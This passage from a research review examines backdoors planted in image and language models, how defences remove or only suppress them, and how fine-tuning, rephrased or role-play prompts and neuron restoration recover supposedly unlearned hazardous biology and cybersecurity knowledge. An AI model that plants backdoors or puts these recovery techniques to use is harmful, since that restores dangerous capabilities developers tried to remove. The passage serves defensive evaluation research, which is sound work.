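where W₀ is the backdoored model and W₁ the treated one, and measuring attack success at each value of t. With exact purification, it stayed at or below 2% until the backdoored model made up more than 80% of the mixture. With the other defences, it passed 20% much sooner, when the backdoored model made up little more than half. A short retraining could therefore carry these models back to where the backdoor works.

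Their remedy, path-aware minimization or PAM, fine-tunes the model on ordinary images and on images with a reconstructed trigger and correct labels. At each step, it computes the gradient at a point part of the way back to the backdoored model,

W + ρ × (W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖

and uses that gradient to update the current weights W. The setting ρ is the distance moved towards W₀. The backdoor is stronger at that point, so training continues to push against it after it has stopped working at W.

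The results support the explanation. Against blended noise, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered attack success after retraining from 33.3% to 2.7% and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. The direction of the shift also matters. Min and colleagues combined the same reconstructed triggers with FT-SAM, which also computes gradients at shifted weights but shifts them in the direction that raises the loss most. With this combination, attack success returned to between 92% and 100%.

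PAM was less reliable on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, where attack success after retraining averaged 7.5% and reached 14.3% for one trigger. The paper's claim that average attack success was below 4.5% on all three datasets is therefore too strong. PAM also needs a usable reconstruction of the trigger, and Min and colleagues tested it only on image classifiers.

### When removing one backdoor suppresses others

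Reconstructing a trigger would be unnecessary if training a model to ignore a known trigger also made it ignore unknown ones. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, published in June, tested this in six language models with between 1 and 8 billion weights. They used fine-tuning and no masks. Each model had eight backdoors, each triggered by its own sequence of three unusual words:

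- two switched the output to French or German;
- two made it describe something positive or negative;
- two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE";
- two put the text in upper or lower case.

To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on web text, inserting the trigger into 1% of the samples and leaving the normal text that followed unchanged. A control model trained on the same kind of text without triggers kept its backdoors, so further training alone does not explain the results.

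In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Removing either sentiment backdoor suppressed it much less, and removing the "BOB" backdoor had almost no effect on it. Most effects between pairs were mutual. The fixed sentences were the main exception, since both still appeared almost every time after any backdoor from another class was removed. Scores on three standard tests stayed within one point of the backdoored model's.

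The effect also held between backdoors planted at different stages of training. The developers of Gaperon, a French-English model family, planted its language-switching backdoors during the original training, and Bouger and colleagues added the others later. In the 8-billion-weight version, removing either language backdoor removed the other and weakened the later lower-case one. Removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both language backdoors.

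Bouger and colleagues argue that removal spreads when two backdoors require similar internal changes. For each attention head and neuron block, they measured how far its activity on triggered text moved during a removal. They then compared the pattern of movements with the one produced by removing the tested backdoor directly:

distance = sum over components of |movement in this removal − movement in direct removal|

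The smaller this distance, the less often the tested backdoor still worked, with a rank correlation above 0.9 in Llama-3.1-8B and about 0.7 in the larger Gaperon model. But the distance may partly measure the same result it is meant to explain, because once a model stops answering a trigger in French, its activity on that trigger will probably resemble that of any other model that has stopped, whatever the cause.

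Bouger and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation for part of the effect, which is that the models may have learned to ignore any three odd words in the middle of a text. This can't explain all of it, because the fixed-sentence triggers had the same form and survived. When they replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. These two backdoors had affected each other only weakly before the change, so the test does not settle how much the form of the trigger matters.

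In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues plant a "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to refuse when that trigger appears. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) had already proposed planting known backdoors, after finding that unknown ones then cluster with them in the model's internal activity. In the main experiments of the 2026 paper, every backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, but the trigger could be an inserted word, a literary style or a sentence structure. Iwahana and colleagues report that removing the dummy substantially reduced the success of the unknown backdoor in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The defender must know what the attacker wanted the model to do, but not the trigger. Some of the reduction could also come from extra refusal training, since the last stage uses 200 harmful requests paired with refusals.

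Bouger and colleagues did not report fine-tuning their treated models to see whether any backdoor returned, so their results show only that the backdoors were suppressed. The image experiments give particular reason to doubt that the backdoors that stopped working as a side effect would stay suppressed. Exact purification held up because it trained on the real trigger with correct answers. Bouger and colleagues did similar training for the backdoor they targeted in each run, but not for the others, so a little retraining might bring the others back more easily.

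## Fine-tuning after removal: what returns, and how fast

A little retraining restored backdoors in image classifiers that several defences seemed to have cleaned, although training a clean classifier on the same images produced almost no backdoor behaviour. This comparison is harder to make for concepts and facts in language models, because any model learns something about a subject from text about it. If a score rises after fine-tuning, the knowledge may have survived, the model may have learned it again, or the training may have repaired damage that the removal caused.

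### Concepts that return after neuron pruning

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, fine-tuned three small language models, DistilBERT (66 million weights), DistilGPT2 (82 million) and GPT-2, to label the names of people, places and organisations, using three passes over about 15,000 sentences. To prune neurons tied to place names, they ranked all neurons by the difference between their average activation on place names and on other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero. They then retrained the models on the labelling task.

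The table gives F1 scores for labelling all kinds of names. F1 combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its labels that are correct, and 1 is a perfect score.

| | Before pruning | After pruning | Two passes of retraining | Eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
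| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT regained nearly all of its performance within two passes, which was not much faster than the three it had needed to learn the task originally. The retraining also used sentences with the place names labelled. The models may have drawn on surviving knowledge, learned the task again, or both.

The pruning was not very specific either. In DistilBERT, F1 fell by about 95% for place names and by 96% for names in general. In DistilGPT2, deleting random neurons did more damage than deleting the place-name neurons, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the place-name neurons were the crucial ones.

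After retraining, the neurons that responded most to place names were distributed differently across the layers. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share fell from 22% to 9%, while the fourth layer's rose from 14% to 20%. DistilGPT2 showed a similar shift towards earlier layers, and in GPT-2 the neurons spread out more evenly. The comparison with random pruning can't show whether this movement is specific to the concept, because the paper gives two incompatible starting distributions for DistilGPT2, with 26% of the responsive neurons in the last layer in one and 7% in the other.

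Neurons that took over responding to place names had often responded to similar concepts before. One neuron in DistilBERT's fifth layer originally responded most to words such as "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two passes its strongest words included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight passes they included "Bronze" again. Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons are primed to relearn the concept, but warn that the relationship is loose. If so, pruning the neurons most responsive to a concept leaves others that training can quickly use to rebuild it.

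Recovery through fine-tuning differs from self-repair, which McGrath and co-authors described in 2023. In self-repair, later layers compensate for an ablation immediately, without any training. Suppose an attention head adds 3 to the score of the right answer. If ablating it causes a later head that had added nothing to add 2, the score falls by only 1, and the ablated head looks less important than it was. An experimenter can separate the two effects by testing the model immediately after the ablation and again after fine-tuning. The first result already includes any self-repair, so only a change between the two tests can be due to training. In DistilBERT, self-repair evidently could not compensate for the loss of half the neurons.

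### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to separate recovery from new learning. They fine-tuned on some of the removed facts and tested the model on others:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could infer from one another, and split them at random into a training group T and a test group V.
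2. Apply the unlearning method to both groups.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
4. Measure its accuracy on V.

After fine-tuning on T, a model could get the answers in V from general knowledge, from the facts in T, or from what was already in its weights. If the facts are independent and too specific to guess, correct answers must come from what was already in the weights. Suppose T contains the year the World Health Organization was founded and V contains the year of an unrelated treaty. Learning the first date can't teach the model the second. But if unlearning left both dates in the weights and only trained the model to avoid giving them, fine-tuning on the first may undo that avoidance and bring back the second too.

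Deeb and Roger's definition of complete removal is that the weights after unlearning would be no different if the fact had been different. The organisation was founded in 1948. Had it been founded in 1949, the original weights θ would have encoded that year instead, but the weights after unlearning, U(θ), should carry no trace of which year was right. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the right answer and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. High accuracy on V means that this quantity is well above zero.

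Facts that meet the independence requirement are hard to find. Someone who knows that Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's father can work out that Ann is Carl's grandmother. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) used such family relationships and found that removing one fact so that it could not be inferred might require removing more than ten others. If such facts were divided between T and V, a model could answer questions in V by reasoning from T.

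Deeb and Roger therefore used the years of major twentieth-century events, a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, and questions from MMLU grouped into subjects that share little information. They also made up random birthdays for random names, and had to teach these to the model first. In each run they fine-tuned the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157.

The study tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on a retain set; RMU; and training on incorrect answers. It used settings that lowered accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%. Unlearning used plain sentences, while fine-tuning and testing used multiple-choice questions, to check that a method removed the fact and not just one way of stating it.

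They then calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of unlearned model on V / accuracy of original model on V

with both models fine-tuned on T first. Fine-tuning the original as well matters because practice with multiple-choice questions could raise any model's score. For facts learned in the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method.

The 88% recovery rate overstates how much knowledge survived, because both accuracies include lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 70.4%. With four choices, guessing gives 25%, so even a model that had lost everything would have a recovery rate of 31%. The unlearned model would have kept about 83% of the original's advantage over guessing. Even with this correction, most of the information was evidently still in the weights.

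Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the retain set had fallen to 25%, but fine-tuning still brought back much of the accuracy on the event years. It often did so even when they dropped the requirement to preserve other abilities. The need to keep the model useful therefore does not explain why these methods failed to remove the facts.

Deeb and Roger used the birthdays to check the test itself. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy on V after fine-tuning on T, which is not far above guessing, so the facts in T revealed little about those in V. To make a model that certainly still contained the birthdays, they taught it the facts by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. They used other birthdays as the retain set, so that the model had to stop giving particular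 people's birthdays rather than refuse the whole subject. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and fine-tuning on some of them quickly raised it to 83% on the rest.

The birthdays also gave the only result that looks like removal. When the researchers taught the model the birthdays in the usual way and then unlearned them, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, that is about the accuracy the model without the birthdays reached. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts superficially, which makes them easier to remove. They used only one such dataset, but the result is a reason to be cautious about benchmarks like TOFU, in which researchers also teach a model invented facts before removing them.

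The test could miss surviving facts if a method hid each one in a different part of the network, because uncovering T might then leave V hidden. It also does not suit general skills such as programming, because practice on one problem helps with others.

### Recovery and collapse

A model can also fail to recover because unlearning has wrecked it. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compared relearning with a measure of how much each unlearning method had changed the model. For every weight they computed the squared gradient on a body of text, averaged over samples. If F is the list of these averages before unlearning and F′ the list afterwards, then

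shift = ‖F − F′‖ / ‖F‖

The shift measures how much the model's sensitivity to its weights has changed on a given text, but not whether the model has lost any knowledge. It was measured on the forget set, on related text that the model should still handle well, and on general text from Wikipedia. A model counts as effectively unchanged if all three shifts are below 1.5%. It counts as globally destroyed if the shift on general text is more than 1% and at least three-quarters of the larger of the other two. In Llama-3.1-8B, RMU produced a shift of 7.05% on the forget set and only 0.24% on general text, while gradient ascent produced a shift of 4.17% on the forget set and 15.26% on general text.

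Ataee and Triantafillou then fine-tuned each model on 50 documents from the WMDP forget set for five passes, about 65 training steps. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's percentage accuracy before and after this fine-tuning. Adaptive-RMU and SimNPO are variants of methods already introduced. DPO trains a model to prefer one answer over another, and LoKU uses squared gradients to choose the starting point for its update.

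| | WMDP biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 69.8 | 65.7 |
| RMU | 32.9 → 69.4 | 64.7 → 64.6 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.9 → 68.7 | 61.4 → 64.6 |
| NPO | 52.9 → 69.4 | 62.9 → 64.7 |
| SimNPO | 50.2 → 69.7 | 60.8 → 65.1 |
| DPO | 64.1 → 69.8 | 64.1 → 65.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 → 24.7 | 26.8 → 28.7 |
| Gradient difference | 24.7 → 27.2 | 24.0 → 25.7 |
| LoKU | 23.4 → 24.8 | 25.3 → 25.9 |

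The last three methods resisted relearning, but that resistance is worth little because they had also reduced general knowledge to about the level of guessing. They look like the only methods that worked if you judge by biology alone. Three other methods had barely changed the model, so there was nothing to recover.

The five models that had changed without collapsing recovered almost completely. Ataee and Triantafillou report that models with larger shifts on the forget set regained more accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.65 across 11 models. This correlation probably arises partly because a model can regain only what it has lost. DPO regained 6 percentage points in biology and RMU regained 37, but both recovered at least 98% of their loss, as did SimNPO. NPO and Adaptive-RMU recovered about 97%. The amount regained therefore mostly reflects how much each method had suppressed, and gives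 little reason to call any of the five more durable.

Destroying a model's general abilities does not guarantee that the unwanted knowledge is gone either. Gradient ascent reduced Zephyr-7B's general-knowledge score to 26%, yet the same fine-tuning restored about 17 of the 30 points lost on the biology and cybersecurity questions. Gradient difference left Zephyr in a similar state, but fine-tuning then restored almost nothing.

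Some of the recovery may have been new learning, because the fine-tuning documents came from the forget set. Models that were barely changed by unlearning gained at most 0.7 points in biology, so the documents added little to what the original model already knew. A model that had never learned the subject might have gained much more, but Ataee and Triantafillou did not test one.

### Controls for a relearning test

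The most informative comparison is with a model that never learned the removed material, fine-tuned in exactly the same way. If all three accuracies below come from models that have had the same fine-tuning, then

surviving advantage = (treated − never learned) / (original − never learned)

Fine-tuning after unlearning can teach a model new knowledge as well as restore what survived. Suppose that unlearning lowers a model's accuracy from 70% to 26% and that fine-tuning raises it to 60%, a gain of 34 points. If the same fine-tuning takes a model without the knowledge from 25% to 45%, and the original model stays at 70%, then the original leads that model by 25 points and the unlearned model leads it by 15, so 60% of the advantage has survived. If the model without the knowledge also reached 60%, the test would give no evidence that anything had survived.

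Such a model is rarely available at full size. Using independent facts, as Deeb and Roger did, largely avoids the need for one, but they could directly confirm that the facts were independent only for the birthdays. Llama had already learned the historical dates and the other facts, so they had to rely on judgement for those.

All the models in a comparison also need the same training examples, number of steps and batch size, and the same limits on how their weights can change. Ataee and Triantafillou, for example, kept all of these the same and trained only small matrices added to each model, a technique called LoRA. Changing all the weights might have recovered more of the removed behaviour.

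It helps to measure accuracy at several points during fine-tuning. With enough suitable text, even a model that never had the knowledge will acquire it, so a single late measurement can hide a large difference in speed. A very early one can miss knowledge that takes a few more steps to recover. Recovery times from different papers are also hard to compare because the amount of training varies widely, from 65 steps on a few dozen documents to two passes over 15,000 labelled sentences.

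The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, matters as much as the number of steps. If it is too low, the model hardly changes, and if it is too high, training can destroy the knowledge it was meant to recover. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, each double the last, and kept the best result. With a wider search, they also recovered facts from a model that other researchers had trained to resist fine-tuning. Ataee and Triantafillou used a single learning rate, so a model that resisted their attack might not have resisted at a different rate. Searching for the best result slightly favours the attacker, since some settings will do better by chance, so the comparison models should get the same search.

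Finally, the tester has to check whether fine-tuning is recovering the removed knowledge or repairing the model in general, for example by tracking unrelated abilities. In the TRIAGE experiment, the RMU model's biology accuracy more than doubled while its general knowledge stayed level, so general repair can't explain the change. But its accuracy also rose, from 60% to 77.5%, on a small set of biology questions it was supposed to keep answering. RMU had disrupted the surrounding subject as well, and fine-tuning undid both effects.

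Another way is to damage a second model to the same extent without targeting the concept, then retrain it. Lo and colleagues did this by randomly pruning DistilGPT2, which also returned to its original performance, though more slowly. Recovery after pruning is therefore not limited to models that have lost a chosen concept.

### Harmless fine-tuning and deliberate recovery

Someone who fine-tunes a model may be trying to recover removed knowledge or may have no idea that there is any. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, tested both situations with an unlearning method of their own, K-FADE. It raises the loss on the forget set while changing predictions on the retain set as little as possible. Each step is

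new w = w + s × G⁻¹g

where g is the direction that makes the forget set less likely most quickly, s is the step size, and G measures how strongly changes to the weights alter predictions on the retain set.

If two weights have g = (1, 1) and predictions on the retain set are 100 times as sensitive to the second weight as to the first, K-FADE moves the weights in the direction (1, 0.01). Nearly all the change is in the first weight, which affects predictions on other text less. The full matrix G would be far too large to store for a language model, so McKinney and colleagues approximate it.

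K-FADE lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP biology score from 64.3% to 30.1%, about the same as RMU, and it disturbed the model's answers to ordinary instructions less. McKinney and colleagues then fine-tuned models treated with K-FADE, RMU and a third method, ELM, which trains a model to give harmless, fluent text on the forbidden subject. They used 200 training steps with eight samples each and included the original model for comparison. They tried three kinds of text:

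- general Wikipedia articles;
- harmless biology papers from the WMDP retain set;
- a small part of the biology forget set.

No method was robust. Nearly all the lost biology performance returned within the 200 steps, and training on Wikipedia articles alone restored the models treated with RMU and ELM to their original scores. General articles could hardly have taught these models so much specialised biology in 200 steps, so this is good evidence that the knowledge had survived. K-FADE's removal held up best against training on the Wikipedia articles but failed against the biology papers. It may have done better on Wikipedia partly because its updates were designed to leave predictions on Wikipedia text almost unchanged, so further training on such text would do little to reverse them. However, RMU had also used Wikipedia as retain data, and its effect still disappeared.

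McKinney and colleagues propose that developers save the change that unlearning made to the weights and apply it again after fine-tuning:

new weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

If unlearning had moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.47, the developer would subtract another 0.03 from whatever value it had after fine-tuning. Reapplying the saved change in this way takes almost no computation, because the developer does not have to run the unlearning method again. It lowered the biology score even in models fine-tuned on the forget set, but it restored only part of the unlearning. It worked considerably better with K-FADE's saved change than with those of the other methods. McKinney and colleagues measured the result by the biology score, so it is unclear how much of a customer's own fine-tuning would survive the correction.

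Whether this remedy is available depends on who has the weights. People who can only send prompts can't fine-tune a model. Customers of a fine-tuning service supply the training data, but the developer keeps the weights and can screen the data, reapply the saved change and test the result before making the model available. Developers can do the same after their own updates to a model. A customer might still try to recover the removed knowledge through the service, but would get back a model that the developer had already corrected.

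Once the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can choose the data, try many learning rates and keep the best result. Deliberate recovery may not require the dangerous material. Deeb and Roger's attack uses some of the removed facts to bring back others, and the harmless biology papers in the K-FADE experiment contained none of the forbidden text. McKinney and colleagues say that their method does not effectively defend models with public weights. Users could also restore the removed knowledge by accident, as fine-tuning on harmless instructions partly did in the pruned chat models, and the developer would be unable to reapply the removal.

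## New questions and internal measurements: what unlearned models still hold

Someone who can only send prompts to a model has to find a question that unlearning did not cover to recover removed knowledge. A developer can also look for the knowledge inside the model without training it further. Microsoft Research and Anthropic each posted a study of one of these approaches in November 2026. Both found that models that scored well on standard unlearning tests had often kept the knowledge they seemed to have lost.

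### How the forget-quality score works

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, August 2026) compared six unlearning methods on one small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion weights. The team, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, summarised the paper in *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, a Microsoft Research post from November 2026. They fine-tuned the model on all of TOFU, a set of 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They then used each method to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors.

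Four of the methods change the weights: NPO, RMU, SimNPO (which simplifies NPO's loss) and AltPO (which also rewards plausible alternative answers). The other two change only the input. ICUL puts example questions and answers before each question, including the question itself with a wrong answer. SPUL learns a short list of vectors to place in front of the prompt.

The usual measure of success on TOFU is forget quality, which compares the unlearned model with a reference model fine-tuned only on the authors to be kept. For each question about a forgotten author, both models get a truth ratio:

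truth ratio = average probability of wrong answers / probability of the reworded right answer

If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.08 and the wrong ones an average of 0.02, the ratio is 0.25. A model that was never trained on text about the author should give right and wrong answers more similar probabilities, so its ratios should be closer to 1. They will not all equal 1, because some answers sound more natural than others, so the comparison needs a reference model.

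A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two sets of ratios by finding the value at which the share of questions with lower ratios differs most between the models. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) explains that forget quality is the p-value of this test, the chance of a difference at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. A score near 1 therefore means the test found no sign of a difference.

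With two authors to forget, SimNPO scored 0.999, NPO and AltPO 0.919, and RMU 0.765. On the 40 questions about these two authors, those scores correspond to maximum differences of only three, five and six questions respectively, so the ranking of the four methods means little.

The two prompt-based methods scored lower, and their scores fell as the forget set grew. ICUL went from 0.405 with 2 authors to 0.088 with 10 and 0.006 with 20, and SPUL from 0.266 to 0.006 and 0.001. Gupta and colleagues conclude that these methods collapse on larger forget sets. But the scores are p-values, which also fall when the test includes more questions, even if the difference between the models stays the same. Calculated from the p-values, ICUL's maximum difference was 20% of the questions with 2 authors, 12.5% with 10 and about 12% with 20. The difference did not grow, and the 40 questions in the 2-author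 test may have been too few to detect it. The evidence against SPUL is stronger, because it also scored only about 0.23 on material the model should keep, compared with 0.48 to 0.53 for the methods that change the weights.

### Rephrased questions and automated attacks

Gupta and colleagues then attacked the four models with changed weights, using the 40 questions about the two forgotten authors. They did not attack ICUL and SPUL, because both had low forget quality. A separate language model turned each question into eight types of prompt: role-play, appeals to authority, false system instructions, direct requests, hypothetical framing, multiple choice, step-by-step answers and text to complete. When a prompt failed, the same model revised it and tried again. A judge model, fine-tuned on TOFU, scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the right answer it revealed, and any score above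 0.2 counted as a success.

The table gives success rates in percent.

| | Forget quality | All eight types | Direct request | Multiple choice | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | – | 87.5 | – | – | – |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 | 77.5 | 47.5 | 72.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 | 80.0 | 50.0 | 77.5 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 45.0 | 75.0 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 70.0 | 95.0 |

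Unlearning lowered the success rate by only 3 to 15 percentage points. Appeals to authority and false system instructions worked best overall, at 82.5% to 90%, but direct requests, the plainest type, did almost as well. So the forget-quality scores are probably high more because of what they measure than because the standard questions are polite. The score compares the probabilities of prepared answers, and a model can score well on that comparison while still writing the old answer when asked.

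The success rates are hard to interpret because Gupta and colleagues give no rate for a model that never saw the two authors' biographies, although measuring forget quality already requires such a model. Some answers are easy to guess. In the paper's main example, a model treated with SimNPO correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author whose surname is Al-Kuwaiti. If a model without the biographies scored 20% on these attacks, NPO would have left 78% of the untreated model's advantage over it in place, compared with 47% if it scored 60%.

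The judge also makes mistakes. One annotator checked ten responses without seeing the scores and disagreed with the judge on three. Two were wrong answers that the judge had counted as leaks, and one was a full disclosure that scored 0.190, just under the threshold. One of the wrong answers scored 0.739. It gave the wrong occupations for an author's parents but was worded almost exactly like the right answer, and a higher threshold would not have caught it. Gupta and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.92 between the judge's scores and a measure of word overlap, but a false answer worded like the right one also has high word overlap. Repeated attempts create more opportunities for this kind of error.

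Guesses and errors can't explain every success, however. The model treated with NPO reproduced word for word a long sentence about how one author's parents had influenced his style, and the one treated with AltPO named the right literary prize. The amounts that different methods leaked on each question were also only weakly correlated, at −0.02 to 0.29. If most successes had been lucky guesses on easy questions, all the methods should have leaked on the same questions, though noise in the judge's scores could also have weakened the correlations.

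Translating the questions into seven languages recovered much less. Of 1,116 responses, 33 (2.95%) shared enough words with the right answer to count as leaks. German had the highest rate, at 10% for every method, while Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had none. These were single questions without the automated revisions, and Gupta and colleagues warn against comparing the rates directly. It is also unclear how much of the result is due to unlearning, because the model had learned the biographies in English, and a 3-billion-weight model might have failed to answer in Hindi even before unlearning.

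### Choosing a letter and ranking the answers

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that other researchers had modified to forget cybersecurity knowledge. According to the post's summary, most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. Shone did the work as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program, and the post appeared on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, which the company uses for research notes and early findings that it does not think warrant a full publication.

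According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), the study covered 23 model versions and used the cybersecurity questions from WMDP. To answer a question in the standard test, a model has to interpret the options, identify the correct one, match it to its letter and output that letter. Unlearning can lower the score by disrupting any of these steps. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) had already criticised multiple-choice accuracy as too narrow a measure that can depend on spurious correlations.

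Shone and Dunlap instead left out the letters and compared the probabilities the model gives the text of each answer. Suppose the original model gives the right answer a probability of 0.08 and the three wrong ones 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, and unlearning divides each by 100. The model will now almost never write the right answer, but that answer is still the most likely of the four. A loss such as NPO's, which makes old answers less likely without specifying what should replace them, could easily have this effect.

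In 14 of the 23 versions, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. Random ranking would put it first on a quarter of them. But a model with no knowledge of cybersecurity might do better than that, because the right answer may be the most natural continuation of the question. Choosing questions the original model got right makes this more likely, since some of those will be easy to guess. Testing a model trained on filtered data would show how much of the result comes from guessing based on the wording.

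A high rank also does not show that a model would be useful to an attacker. Infobae points out that the study did not test whether any of the 14 models could help someone carry out a cyberattack. A model that can pick the right answer out of four may be unable to produce it without seeing the options.

### Disturbing a computation or suppressing its result

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in an unlearned model with the same neuron in the original. Each neuron in a transformer adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. If unlearning raises a neuron's activation on some text from 0.2 to 10, the neuron's contribution becomes 50 times as large and may overwhelm those of other neurons.

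They found this kind of disturbance in the methods that did best on the standard test. Infobae reports that certain neurons became 20 to 100 times as active on cybersecurity text but stayed weak on other text. Their output acts as noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, with the topic as the trigger. RMU's loss also trains a model to do something close to this.

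The test's design may favour this mechanism. The methods train on a collection of cybersecurity documents, but WMDP's questions cover facts that need not appear in those documents. A method that deleted exactly the facts in the documents would leave the model able to answer many of the questions, while a disturbance triggered by the whole topic affects all of them. According to Infobae, Shone and Dunlap similarly argue that a technique which really erased the information might do worse on current tests. Such a disturbance should also affect harmless questions on the same subject. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) checks for this damage by adding harmless questions close to the forbidden material to WMDP. It also adds deliberate attempts to extract the unlearned information.

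After unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR (a method designed to resist later fine-tuning), the model instead seems to compute the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it shortly before the output, much as a ROME edit overrides the original fact without deleting it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, adds that a group of neurons already active on every kind of text became 3 to 50 times as active, and hundreds of times as active with TAR. Because those neurons respond to all text, the damage extends beyond cybersecurity.

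These two mechanisms need different tests. If a model computes the answer and then suppresses it, a measurement in the middle layers may find it. If noise disrupts the computation early, the answer may never form at any layer, even though the weights that would produce it are still there. Not finding the answer in the model's activity is therefore weaker evidence of removal for the methods that score best on the standard test.

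### Restoring a few dozen neurons

Shone and Dunlap tested their explanation by reversing the changes. In several of the unlearned versions, returning a few dozen neurons (one of the models had about 460,000) to their state before unlearning moved some of the suppressed correct answers back to first place, 凤凰网 reports. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

The random control shows that undoing an arbitrary small part of the unlearning would not have worked, but the restored neurons may still have brought back some of the knowledge, since their values came from a model that had it. This is unlikely to explain much of the recovery, because a few dozen neurons could hardly hold the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions. Putting the same neurons into a model that never had the knowledge would test this directly. Another useful control would be to restore neurons that unlearning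 had changed just as much but that Shone and Dunlap had not selected, because most randomly chosen neurons had probably changed very little.

Another experiment avoids the problem because it only takes something away. In models treated with K-FADE and a method called CUT, unlearning shifted the internal activity on cybersecurity questions mainly in one direction. If h is the list of activations and d is that direction, scaled to length 1, then removing it gives

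new h = h − (h · d) × d

where h · d measures how far h extends along d. This raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from between 32% and 47% to between 72% and 84%. A single direction contains almost no information about individual answers, so the knowledge must have come from the rest of the model.

Before the direction was removed, the right answer ranked first on fewer than half the questions, so these models would not have counted among the 14 of 23 if the percentages refer to the same questions. Yet they still had much of the knowledge. The ranking test can evidently miss knowledge that a disturbance is blocking, so some of the other nine versions may have kept more than their rankings suggest.

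All 23 versions were public research models, not Anthropic's commercial ones. According to Inc. Russia, the results apply to these models and methods and do not prove that complete removal is impossible. Because neither experiment involved further training, the results are still harder to dismiss as new learning than recovery after fine-tuning, such as Deeb and Roger found.

### Whether RMU and NPO erase knowledge

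Two papers from September 2026 disagree about what these methods achieve. Dingeto, in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, classifies RMU and NPO as erasure. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, argue that existing methods create only an illusion of forgetting.

Dingeto's method borrows from a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among false ones and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. The model reads a question with its possible answers, and the method records the activations at the last token of each answer. From questions that the model answers correctly, it calculates

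w = average of (activations at the right answer − mean activations at the wrong answers)

For a new question, the answer whose activations project furthest along w is treated as the one the model recognises. The direction w is always tested on different questions from those used to calculate it.

This readout usually finds the right answer when a model holds it but does not give it. When prompts told eight models to answer falsely, the readout identified the right answer in 70% to 87% of cases, compared with 28% to 40% on questions the models could not answer. It also scored 93% on a model that other researchers had trained to show its abilities only after a password, and 90% on one treated with the circuit-breaker method, which changes a model's internal representations of harmful text.

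After unlearning, the readout's accuracy fell close to its level on unknown questions.

| | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, RMU | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RMU, biology | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NPO, biology | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU, biology | 0.91 | 0.46 | – |
| Zephyr-7B, NPO, biology | 0.91 | 0.51 | – |

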